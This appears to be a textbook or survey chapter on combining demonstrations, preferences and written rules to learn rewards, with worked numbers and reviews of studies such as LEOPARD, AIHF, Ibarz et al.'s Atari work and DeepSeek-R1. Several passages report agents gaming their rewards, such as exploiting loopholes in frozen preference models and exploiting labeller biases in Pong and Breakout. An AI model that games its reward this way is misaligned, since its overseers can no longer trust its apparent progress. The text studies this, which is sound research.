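The written weights matter only through the behaviour they produce in training. If two possible rewards differ only in how they value something absent from the training environment, the rule gives no evidence about which is right. For example, a cart rule that the designer tested in an empty room gives almost no evidence about how much people mind a near miss.

The proportionality sign leaves out a constant that is hard to compute. The probabilities have to sum to one over every rule the designer could have written, and each rule requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples possible rules. The other sums over trajectories instead, which makes the written rule equivalent to β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training. The more reliable the designer, the more demonstrations the rule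 counts as.

They tested the idea on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The training maps contained only dirt and grass around the target. In one version, the rule gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with no term for lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that took the rule literally often went into the lava. Their agent instead drew a sample of rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. Some of these rewards penalised lava heavily, so the agent avoided it, and did so reliably when each type of terrain had its own feature. The method also worked when the agent had only 50 raw measurements for each square, but it worked much less well when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

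A program supplied the rules in these tests, so the tests don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistake the formula assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the worst also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

### The cart's posterior

In the cart example, suppose there are three candidate rewards. "Speed only" is the written rule, "comfort only" is the preference score, and "both" is their sum.

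| Route | Speed only | Both | Comfort only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, brushes past | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| B, expert's way | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C, stands still | −10 | −8.5 | 1.5 |
| D, new way | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

All three are equally plausible at the start, and β = 1. The expert, who did not know route D, chose B from A, B and C. If "both" is the true reward, the probability of this choice is

e⁴ / (e³ + e⁴ + e^−8.5) = 0.73.

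A person also prefers D to A in a comparison. The likelihoods of the written rule, in the fourth row below, are assumptions. A designer who cares only about speed would probably write this rule, and so would one who cares about speed and comfort but tested the rule in an empty room. A designer who cares only about comfort would have little reason to reward arrival.

| | Speed only | Both | Comfort only |
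|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chooses B | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Person prefers D to A | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| **Posterior from these two** | **0.04** | **0.63** | **0.33** |
| Designer writes the rule | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Posterior from all three** | **0.07** | **0.82** | **0.11** |

For the first posterior, the products of the likelihoods are 0.045, 0.676 and 0.353, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.04, 0.63 and 0.33. The comparison is strong evidence against "speed only" but barely distinguishes between the other two. The expert's choice favours "both" over "comfort only" by about two to one, because someone who cared only about comfort would more often have stood still. The rule multiplies those odds by four.

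Route D has the highest average reward under the final posterior, at 4.9, compared with 3.6 for B, 2.6 for A and −7.5 for C, so the cart takes D, the route people want. This average is a weighted sum, 0.89 times the rule plus 0.93 times the preference score. The weights now come from the evidence, although the designer still had to choose the scale of each candidate reward.

Planning for the worst case would leave B and D tied, since the lowest score for each is 1 across the candidates. Adding 10 to every "comfort only" score changes none of that candidate's predictions, but it makes D the sole best choice, with a worst case of 4.5 against 3 for B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem and had to choose a reference point for each reward. In their tests, the behaviour expected in training worked best as that reference point.

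The result also depends on which options the program assumes the expert had. If it wrongly assumes that the expert knew about D, choosing B looks like indifference to speed. The likelihoods of the expert's choice become 0.08, 0.17 and 0.27, and the posterior from the first two pieces of evidence puts 58% on "comfort only". A cart that followed only the most probable reward would not move, but one that averaged over the posterior would still go to D.

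### Demonstrations first, then chosen questions

A program can also use the posterior to choose its next question. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations to form a prior over rewards and then selects pairs of trajectories for people to compare. Bıyık and colleagues (2022) developed the approach further in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

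One way to select a question is by its expected information gain, which Jeon and colleagues also use:

gain = H(answer) − average over rewards of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when the two possible answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the reward were known.

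After the expert's choice alone, the posterior probabilities of the cart's three candidate rewards are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Asking a person to compare D with A would yield only 0.12 bits of information, since the two most probable rewards predict the same answer. Comparing A with C would yield 0.82 bits, the most of any pair, because "speed only" and "both" predict with near certainty that the person prefers A, whereas "comfort only" gives C a 97% chance.

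Jeon and colleagues let a program choose between kinds of feedback in this way. In the environments they tried, demonstrations gave the most information at first and comparisons gave the most later, which supports DemPref's fixed order. This makes sense because a demonstration is a choice from a huge set of options, so it provides evidence against many rewards at once, while a comparison can target one remaining uncertainty about the reward.

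Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that DemPref and its successor both assume the reward is linear in carefully selected features. Both methods also need someone to answer the questions the program generates, which is expensive.

### One ordering for comparisons and demonstrations

A neural network can represent rewards that no short list of features can. But the demonstration formula is then very hard to compute, because its denominator includes every trajectory the expert could have shown. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) avoids this by comparing each demonstration only with trajectories that the program has already recorded.

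Their method, LEOPARD, expresses all the evidence as partial orderings, which rank some pairs of trajectories and leave others unranked. A comparison puts one clip above another. A positive demonstration goes above everything the agent has done. A negative demonstration, which shows what to avoid, goes below it. People can also rank the demonstrations among themselves. For each trajectory τ with others below it, the model contains the factor

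P = exp(βR(τ)) / [exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))],

where R is the learned reward's total and the sum runs over the trajectories τ′ below τ. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the product of these factors, plus a penalty on abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next.

If the cart has tried only A and C, the factor for the expert's route B is the same as before, 0.73 under "both". Once the cart discovers D, LEOPARD ranks D below B as well, and the factor drops to 0.17. The method thus builds in the earlier mistake about the expert's options. Comparisons between the agent's own attempts can rank D above A, but not above the demonstration. Generalisation from other comparisons may still raise D's score.

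Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the learned reward puts every ranked pair in the right order. A loss that low is hard to achieve with many noisy labels. With 256 comparisons, each predicted correctly with 95% confidence, the total loss is about 13.

Training runs in eight rounds. In each round, a scripted teacher compares some of the agent's clips, the reward network trains on all the evidence until its loss levels off, and the agent trains on the new reward. The tests used four simulated tasks, with 64 to 512 comparisons and two or four demonstrations per run. Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with two other methods. One learns a reward from the demonstrations and then adjusts it using the comparisons. The other, adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), combines a preference loss with a discriminator. The table shows the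 true reward at the end of training, averaged over 16 runs, with the other two methods each at their best training setting.

| Task | LEOPARD | Demonstrations, then comparisons | AILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking (grid world) | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander (landing) | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

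These are large differences, but the conditions suited the method. The teacher picked the better clip with exactly the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives, so LEOPARD's model of how people choose was correct by construction. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. The Cliff Walking averages leave out runs with extremely low scores, two of LEOPARD's 16 and seven for the method in the middle column.

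Brown and colleagues also tested whether mixing kinds of feedback works better than using one. They first found how much of each kind gave moderately good results alone, such as 512 comparisons or eight demonstrations for Half Cheetah. They then combined half of each amount.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
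| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | **−34** | **3,000** |
| Comparisons and positive demonstrations | **5,650** | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | **883** | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Combining comparisons with positive demonstrations did better than comparisons alone on all four tasks, but better than demonstrations alone on only two. Those two leads are small relative to the variation between runs. On Half Cheetah, for example, the mixture leads by 630, with standard errors of 386 for the mixture and 555 for demonstrations alone. The mixture looks like a useful safeguard for a designer who doesn't know in advance which kind of feedback will work, rather than a clear improvement.

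Adding more types of feedback didn't always help. On Cliff Walking, positive and negative demonstrations scored 883 to the full mixture's 514, although Brown and colleagues write that the full mixture was best. On Half Cheetah and Ant, replacing half of the positive demonstrations with negative ones lowered the score considerably. These results also depend on counting one demonstration as 64 comparisons on Half Cheetah, 32 on Cliff Walking and 128 on Ant, and those ratios may not match the time real people spend on each.

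### Learning the reward and the policy together

Li and colleagues use demonstrations differently. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for a reward whose best policy would behave like the expert. If θ stands for the parameters of the reward network, the objective is

maximise w₁ · L₁(π_θ) + L₂(R_θ), where π_θ is the policy that maximises L₃(π; R_θ).

L₁ is the log-probability that the policy assigns to the expert's actions. L₂ is the log-probability of people's comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. L₃ is the return under the learned reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The weight w₁ balances the two kinds of data. When w₁ = 0, the problem splits into the usual two steps of fitting a reward to comparisons and then optimising it.

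Solving the inner problem completely after every change to the reward would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between small steps:

1. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on the current reward.
2. The program draws an expert trajectory, a trajectory from the improved policy and a labelled pair.
3. It adjusts the reward to raise the expert's trajectory against the policy's, and the preferred item in the pair against the other.

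Unlike the adjustment for a labelled pair, the adjustment for a demonstration doesn't shrink as the network's predictions improve, but it averages to zero once the policy behaves like the expert. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the process approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the objective, though a larger change still could.

The argument for fitting one reward to all the evidence is that it accounts for how much data each source provides. Usually, a language model first learns to imitate demonstrations and then trains on a reward learned from comparisons. Li and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the final policy corresponds to the sum of two separately estimated rewards, so a poor estimate from a handful of labels counts as much as a good one from thousands.

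They illustrate this with two actions of equal true value. The expert takes each action 50 times, and people prefer the first in six of ten comparisons. The usual procedure yields a policy that takes the first action 60% of the time, ignoring the hundred demonstrations. The joint method pools the counts and gets 56/110, or 51%. The results are the same when the amounts are reversed, with ten demonstrations split six to four and a hundred comparisons split evenly.

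The usual procedure can also exaggerate agreement. If both sources favour the first action by 60 to 40, the procedure multiplies the odds, so the policy takes that action 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of the time. Pooling gives 60%, which reproduces how often people choose the action, but someone who wants the best action every time might prefer 69%.

In their first language-model test, Li and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They used 10,000 of the preferred answers as demonstrations and scored the results with a separate reward model. The scores for the model with 1 billion parameters were as follows.

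| Comparisons used | Usual procedure | AIHF |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

AIHF did better with 5,000 comparisons than the usual procedure with 10,000, and its lead was larger when there were fewer comparisons. This fits the claim in the conference version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), that joint training helps most when the amounts of data are unbalanced. But the demonstrations were answers that had won a comparison, so the two sources were more alike than usual.

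A second test used a model with 7 billion parameters, about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. AIHF raised the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness from 59.5% to 64.8%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, reached 63.2%. A simplified version of AIHF, which adds an imitation term to DPO, also without a separate reward model, reached 64.3%. Most of AIHF's gain over DPO therefore didn't need a jointly learned reward. But in the smaller test, the simplified version scored 0.75 with 5,000 comparisons, far below the full method's 1.17.

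The learned reward itself averaged 72.6% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.2% for a reward trained on comparisons alone. The gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while the scores for chat and safety hardly changed or fell slightly.

The method also beat the usual procedure on three simulated robots, where the demonstrations were high-quality and the comparisons covered only poor and mediocre behaviour. These results are averages over three runs, scored by the simulator's true reward. No people judged the final behaviour in any of these tests, and several of the language benchmarks measure knowledge rather than whether a model does what its users want.

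### When the sources conflict

All these methods depend on a model of people, and multiplying likelihoods can magnify an error in that model. Suppose the cart's program asks its most informative question, and a person answers that standing still is better than brushing past someone. The answer is sensible, but its probability is about 0.00001 under "both" and 0.97 under "comfort only". The earlier posterior was 0.07, 0.82 and 0.11, but "comfort only" is now about 12,500 times as probable as "both". This one answer has outweighed the expert, the earlier comparison and the written rule, so the cart stands still.

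The mistake is in the list of candidates, none of which weights comfort heavily enough. A reward equal to the rule plus five times the preference score gives A −5, B 8, C −2.5 and D 9.5. Under this reward, the new answer has a probability of 0.92, the expert's choice and the earlier comparison are almost certain, and D is the best route. The evidence from people was therefore consistent. Inspecting the posterior would not reveal the mistake, because almost all of its probability is on the wrong reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise say that their method can't work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

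Allowing for careless answers limits how much a mistaken answer can distort the posterior. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the new answer has a probability of at least 0.05 under every candidate. "Comfort only" then rises to 69% and "both" falls to 29%. D is again the best route, averaging 2.4 over this posterior against 1.9 for B.

Some conflicts between sources of reward information are real. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from her words infers with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her past choices infers cake with equal confidence. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to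 temptation. At least one program has a wrong model of her, and the data don't show which.

Multiplying the likelihoods is a poor way to settle this. Suppose each program gives its own favourite a likelihood of 0.99, the other's favourite 0.00001, and soup 0.01. The products are about 0.00001 for toast, 0.00001 for cake and 0.0001 for soup. After normalisation, soup has a probability of 83%, though both programs gave it a likelihood of only 0.01. That conclusion would be justified if both models were correct, but when one is wrong, the result mostly depends on the exact likelihoods they assign to options that both rate as unlikely.

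Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the program should instead retreat to a broader posterior. They start from two conflicting reward functions, one from each source, and set out what a good combination should do:

- If each feature's weight may be wrong in one of the two rewards, the posterior should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.
- It should include all the trade-offs between those in the two rewards.
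- If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the posterior should lead to it too.
- The behaviours that the two rewards favour should be about equally probable.

Their example of the second requirement is an assistant that books a flight. Alice can pay $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two or $9 for one. She said she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant records as weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The first reward selects the $9 flight and the second selects the $1 flight. Combining one weight from each source adds only the $2 flight, because the mixed rewards weight a dollar and an hour equally. The $6 flight is best only if an hour matters between 1.33 and 3 times as much as a dollar, so the second requirement is needed to include it. Since all four flights are then possible, the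 assistant has a reason to ask Alice before it books.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' algorithm, multitask inverse reward design, looks for rewards that fit behaviour in between what the two original rewards would produce, rather than averaging weights. In a toy environment, they found that this method and a variant balanced caution and usefulness well. They recommend the basic method when the agent has to act on the posterior, and the variant when it matters more that the posterior includes the true reward. Brown and colleagues object that the approach needs a lot of computation and is limited to linear rewards in small environments.

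A broad posterior is most useful to an agent that can ask questions and avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest choosing the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ · (average loss of future return from taking a instead of doing nothing).

Q is the expected return of the action, and the average covers all rewards that are still plausible. The agent can start a plan with large effects but should pause before an action that would make it impossible to do what some plausible reward requires. The cart loses half a point under the rule if it waits one second to ask, but nobody can undo a collision.

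The drawback of this caution is that the program has less guidance on how to act when it treats more rewards as possible, and with a large λ it may do nothing at all. The third requirement reduces this problem by accepting whatever the two sources agree on, but it gives no protection if both are wrong in the same way. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that learning from people's behaviour with a wrong model of them can produce a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

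## Using the signals at different stages of training

A designer can also use the signals one after another. Usually the agent first learns to copy the demonstrations, then improves using preferences or a rule. A cart that steers at random seldom crosses the room, so the rule has few arrivals to reward and raters have only aimless turning to compare. Once the cart has learned to copy the expert, it takes route B. If it then trains on the sum of the rule and the preference score, which gives D 5.5 and B 4, it can find D by varying route B. Using the signals in sequence also means the designer doesn't have to convert closeness to the expert into points.

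Training in stages risks letting the last signal decide the outcome. If the second stage uses the rule alone, the cart moves from B, worth 3 points, to A, worth 5, and stops keeping the wide distance it learned from the expert. Unless training continues to use the demonstrations in some form, they determine only where the second stage begins its search.

### Demonstrations, then preferences, in Atari games

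Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this order on nine games while hiding the score from the agent. They wanted to fix two weaknesses in Christiano and colleagues' method. An agent that explores at random produces clips with little to compare, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time.

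An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, or between about 12 and 84 minutes of play. Training then followed these steps:

1. The agent learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. It plays, and an annotator compares pairs of clips from these attempts, each clip 1.7 seconds long.
3. A preference model trains on the labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, now with the preference model's scores as rewards.
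5. For 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, the agent plays and learns from the preference model, the annotator compares new clips, and the preference model trains on all the labels so far.

The demonstrations stay in use during the last step. The agent's memory keeps them permanently, and its loss includes a margin term:

margin loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action in state s, Q is the agent's estimate of the return, and ℓ(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. Suppose the expert swerved, and the agent estimates a return of 2.0 for swerving and 2.4 for driving straight. The loss is (2.4 + 1) − 2.0 = 1.4, and it reaches zero only when the estimate for swerving is higher by at least 1.

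In some experiments the demonstrations also supplied labels. The program paired each clip from step 2 with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as the better one. The 500 initial pairs contained 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels without any work by the annotator.

Ibarz and colleagues used a full budget of 6,800 labels, with 500 given at the start and the rest at a declining rate during training. They also tried budgets of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. A scripted teacher gave the labels in most experiments, and they ran each setting three times. The table shows average scores with the full budget.

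| Game | Expert | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no figure | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
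| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Combining demonstrations with preferences beat pure imitation in seven games according to the paper's abstract, and in all but Private Eye according to its results section. In six games it did so even with the smallest budget.

Demonstrations helped most in games where a beginner rarely scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from preferences alone, presumably because a labeler has no reason to prefer either of two clips in which nothing happens. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. One demonstration episode was often enough for a clear improvement. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, a useful reduction because 6,800 labels take about nine hours to provide.

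The agents still scored far below the expert in most games. The preference model accounts for only a small part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge, because an agent trained with the same demonstrations and the real score reached just 4,640 points. It mattered more in Seaquest, where training on the real score led to 12,400 points. Ibarz and colleagues note that the Seaquest labels failed to convey how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies.

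A weak expert can make the agent perform worse. The tester played Enduro poorly, and the demonstrations lowered the agent's score. In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because the tester never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. But automatic labels improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, preferences without automatic labels seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation.

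Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with contractors as annotators. Human labels gave better results than scripted ones in Beamrider, worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar results in most other games. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome in each clip, but they also rewarded behaviour that looked promising. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which didn't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' labels were mistakes, but these did much harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. These comparisons assume that the goal is a high score, though someone might reasonably want the character to survive.

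Ibarz and colleagues also froze the preference model from their best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the model and its predicted reward kept rising while its score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, annotators could mark down a loophole once it appeared regularly in the clips, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation.

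### The penalty for leaving the fine-tuned model

Language models usually go through the same sequence, from fine-tuning on demonstrated answers to reinforcement learning with a preference model or a verifiable reward. In place of a margin term, many recipes keep a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model, called the reference model π_ref. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

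where x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with the sum running over all possible answers.

Suppose the reference model writes a plain answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. A policy that writes each half the time has a divergence from the reference of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. One that always gives the plain answer has a divergence of 0.11, and one that always gives the unusual answer has 2.30. So the policy can drop a rare kind of answer with little divergence, but specialising in one produces a lot.

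Splitting the logarithm shows how this penalty relates to demonstrations:

−β · KL = β · (average of ln π_ref(y | x)) + β · (entropy of π)

The first term is a demonstration reward, since it rises as the answers become more like those of a model trained to imitate the expert. The second term rewards variety. Training in sequence with this penalty therefore still optimizes a weighted sum of rewards, with β as the weight. However, the penalty measures distance from a model trained on the demonstrations, not from the demonstrations. This reference model is also shaped by its earlier training on general text, and its probabilities are extrapolations for prompts unlike the demonstrated ones.

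The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

With β = 1, it multiplies the odds from the two stages, which is how the usual procedure produced the 69% in Li and colleagues' example. Suppose that after imitation the cart takes route B in 98% of crossings, takes A and D in 1% each, and never stands still. The optimal policies are then as follows.

| Route | After imitation | Rule and preference, β = 1 | Rule and preference, β = 0.25 | Rule alone, β = 0.25 |
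|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brushes past | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 86% |
| B, expert's way | 98% | 95% | 20% | 3% |
| C, stands still | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D, new way | 1% | 4% | 80% | 12% |

With β = 1 the cart hardly improves on the expert, and with β = 0.25 it mostly takes D. C's probability stays at zero however highly the preference model scores it, though a real neural network rarely gives an option a probability of exactly zero. The last column shows the limits of the penalty, since a β low enough for the cart to discover D under a good reward also lets it brush past people under a bad one.

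### Why DeepSeek-R1 used preferences last

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its stages in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a model called R1-Zero without any fine-tuning on demonstrations. The reward was the sum, with equal weights, of a check on the final answer and a check on the format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. R1 was meant to fix this, in four stages:

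1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They came largely from R1-Zero's own correct answers, rewritten by people and a language model in a more natural style.
2. Reinforcement learning used rules only. An added reward measured the share of words in the right language.
3. DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning answers from the stage 2 model, filtered for correctness, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.
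4. A second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. General prompts and preference rewards entered only in the last 400.

R1's first demonstrations came mainly from a model trained with rule-based rewards, which reverses the usual order of demonstrations first and reinforcement learning second. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes stage 1 as a way to avoid instability early in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's own explanation is mostly that users find first-person reasoning more engaging.

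DeepSeek writes the stage 4 reward as the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and a language term, but the first two apply to different prompts. Rules score answers to reasoning prompts and learned models score answers to general ones, so the reward doesn't trade correctness against helpfulness within a single answer. Training on one kind of prompt still affects answers to the other, because the same network learns from both.

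Two learned models scored answers to the general prompts. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged each pair four times, so these preferences were not directly human. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, and it scored both the reasoning and the final answer.

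DeepSeek introduced the preference rewards late because the policy learned to exploit them. When it trained the policy longer on the helpfulness model, the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that rule-based rewards can safely build up reasoning skills while they are still fragile, and that preference rewards become feasible only once those skills are solid. This is plausible, but DeepSeek reports no run with the order reversed.

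Ibarz and colleagues dealt with the same problem by collecting labels throughout training. DeepSeek instead trained only briefly on preference rewards, which limits the damage but also how much the policy can learn from preferences.

The next table shows the model's benchmark scores at each stage of training. Codeforces is a site for programming contests. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers with another model's.

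| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

Stage 1 started again from the base model, so the drop on AIME from R1-Zero isn't forgetting. On the last two tests, the stage 1 model already scored well above R1-Zero, and stage 4 added another 25.5 and 16.7 points. The stage 4 gains are easy to overrate because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs with a prompt in ArenaHard's format, so the reward resembled the test. There is also some human evidence. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Stage 4 included 400 steps with preference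 rewards and 1,300 without them, so the table can't show how much of the stage 4 gains came from the preference rewards.

Other companies took up the recipe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B.

### Forgetting and instability at a switch

A neural network uses the same weights for everything it does. When training switches from one reward to another, it changes those weights to suit the new reward, and behaviour that the new reward doesn't measure can get worse without affecting the loss.

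In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), Tencent's Yuanbao team trained a language model to search the web, using rewards from exact matching, code tests and learned models, including a Bradley–Terry model for search answers. In a preliminary experiment on a small version of the model, search improved steadily while results on most general tests got worse, particularly in mathematics, science and logic.

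Their remedy is a second stage in which every batch contains both search tasks and general problems. The search tasks keep their reward. For the general problems, the team first trained four expert models, in mathematics, coding, logic and science. The search model writes its own answer, and the expert for that subject supplies a score for each token:

ln π_expert(token) − ln π(token)

If the search model chose a token with probability 0.5 and the expert gives it 0.1, the score is −1.61. If the expert gives it 0.9, the score is +0.59. Averaged over the search model's answers, the score is the KL penalty with its sign reversed, but it draws the search model towards a better model instead of holding it near its starting point. Unlike a recorded demonstration, an expert model can score anything the search model writes.

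The team reports competitive search results and better general performance than the model it started from. These are a company's tests of its own product, but the method is common. According to the same report, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 all use some version of it.

Switching reward signals can also destabilise training, because the agent's estimates of future reward were learned from the old signal. Ibarz and colleagues trained on the demonstrations a second time partly for this reason, since the preference model was still untrained during the first pass and gave small random rewards. They also rescaled the model's scores every 100,000 steps because their learning algorithm was very sensitive to the size of the rewards. DeepSeek had to make R1's choice of words less random in stage 4 because the stage 2 setting now led to incoherent text.

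A gradual schedule avoids the jolt by changing the weight on a signal little by little, for example with

λ(t) = λ₀ · (1 − t/T),

where λ is the weight on the demonstration reward, t is the current step and T is the last one. Suppose the cart trains on the rule, the preference score and λ times the demonstration reward. B is best while λ is above 1.25, and D is best after that. Without the preference score, B is best until λ falls to about 2.9, and then A takes over. A slow change gives the designer time to notice the near misses and stop, but it ends with the same reward as a sudden switch, and so with the same best route.

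Ibarz and colleagues tried such a schedule by phasing out the margin term during training. Scores rose in Enduro, where the expert was poor, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on the demonstrations. They give no figures for this test. The results suggest that the right schedule depends on how good the expert is compared with the agent, which can vary by task. Joint training of the kind Li and colleagues propose needs no such schedule because it uses both sources throughout.

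DeepSeek's KL penalty is gradual in a less obvious way. In R1-Zero's training and in stage 2, the latest policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so that the model could move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. If each interval reached its optimum, n intervals with strength β would give

π ∝ π_start · exp(n · r / β),

which is the result of a single interval with strength β/n. Four intervals with β = 1 would take the cart from the second column of its table to the third. Real training doesn't reach the optimum every 400 steps, but the direction is the same. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measures distance from the demonstrations.

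### Alternating between corrections and a proxy reward

Training can also go back and forth between human input and a reward. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, do this with corrections, which are very short demonstrations. A person watches a segment of the agent's behaviour, picks a moment and gives a better action for it. Someone who can't play a whole game well may still be able to do this. The method, ICoPro, repeats three phases:

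1. The agent acts, and a labeller corrects some of its actions.
2. The agent trains on all corrections so far, with the same kind of margin loss as in the Atari study, until it reproduces a set share of them.
3. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which spreads the effect of the corrections to earlier states. The margin loss stays in force so that the agent doesn't forget them.

In its third phase, ICoPro also labels the states that nobody corrected with the actions that a slightly older copy of the agent chooses. This keeps the policy close to its recent version, much as DeepSeek's moving reference model does. Jiang and colleagues reset the optimiser's running averages of past updates at the start of each phase because each phase has a different loss.

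ICoPro was tested on Atari games and simulated highway driving, with corrections for at most 1% of the agent's steps. The labeller was usually a trained agent. The table gives scores for four games at the larger of two label budgets. The column for corrections alone shows the better of two methods.

| Game | Labeller | Proxy alone | Corrections alone | ICoPro | ICoPro without phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
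| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 | 52 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,234 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,224 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 8,398 |

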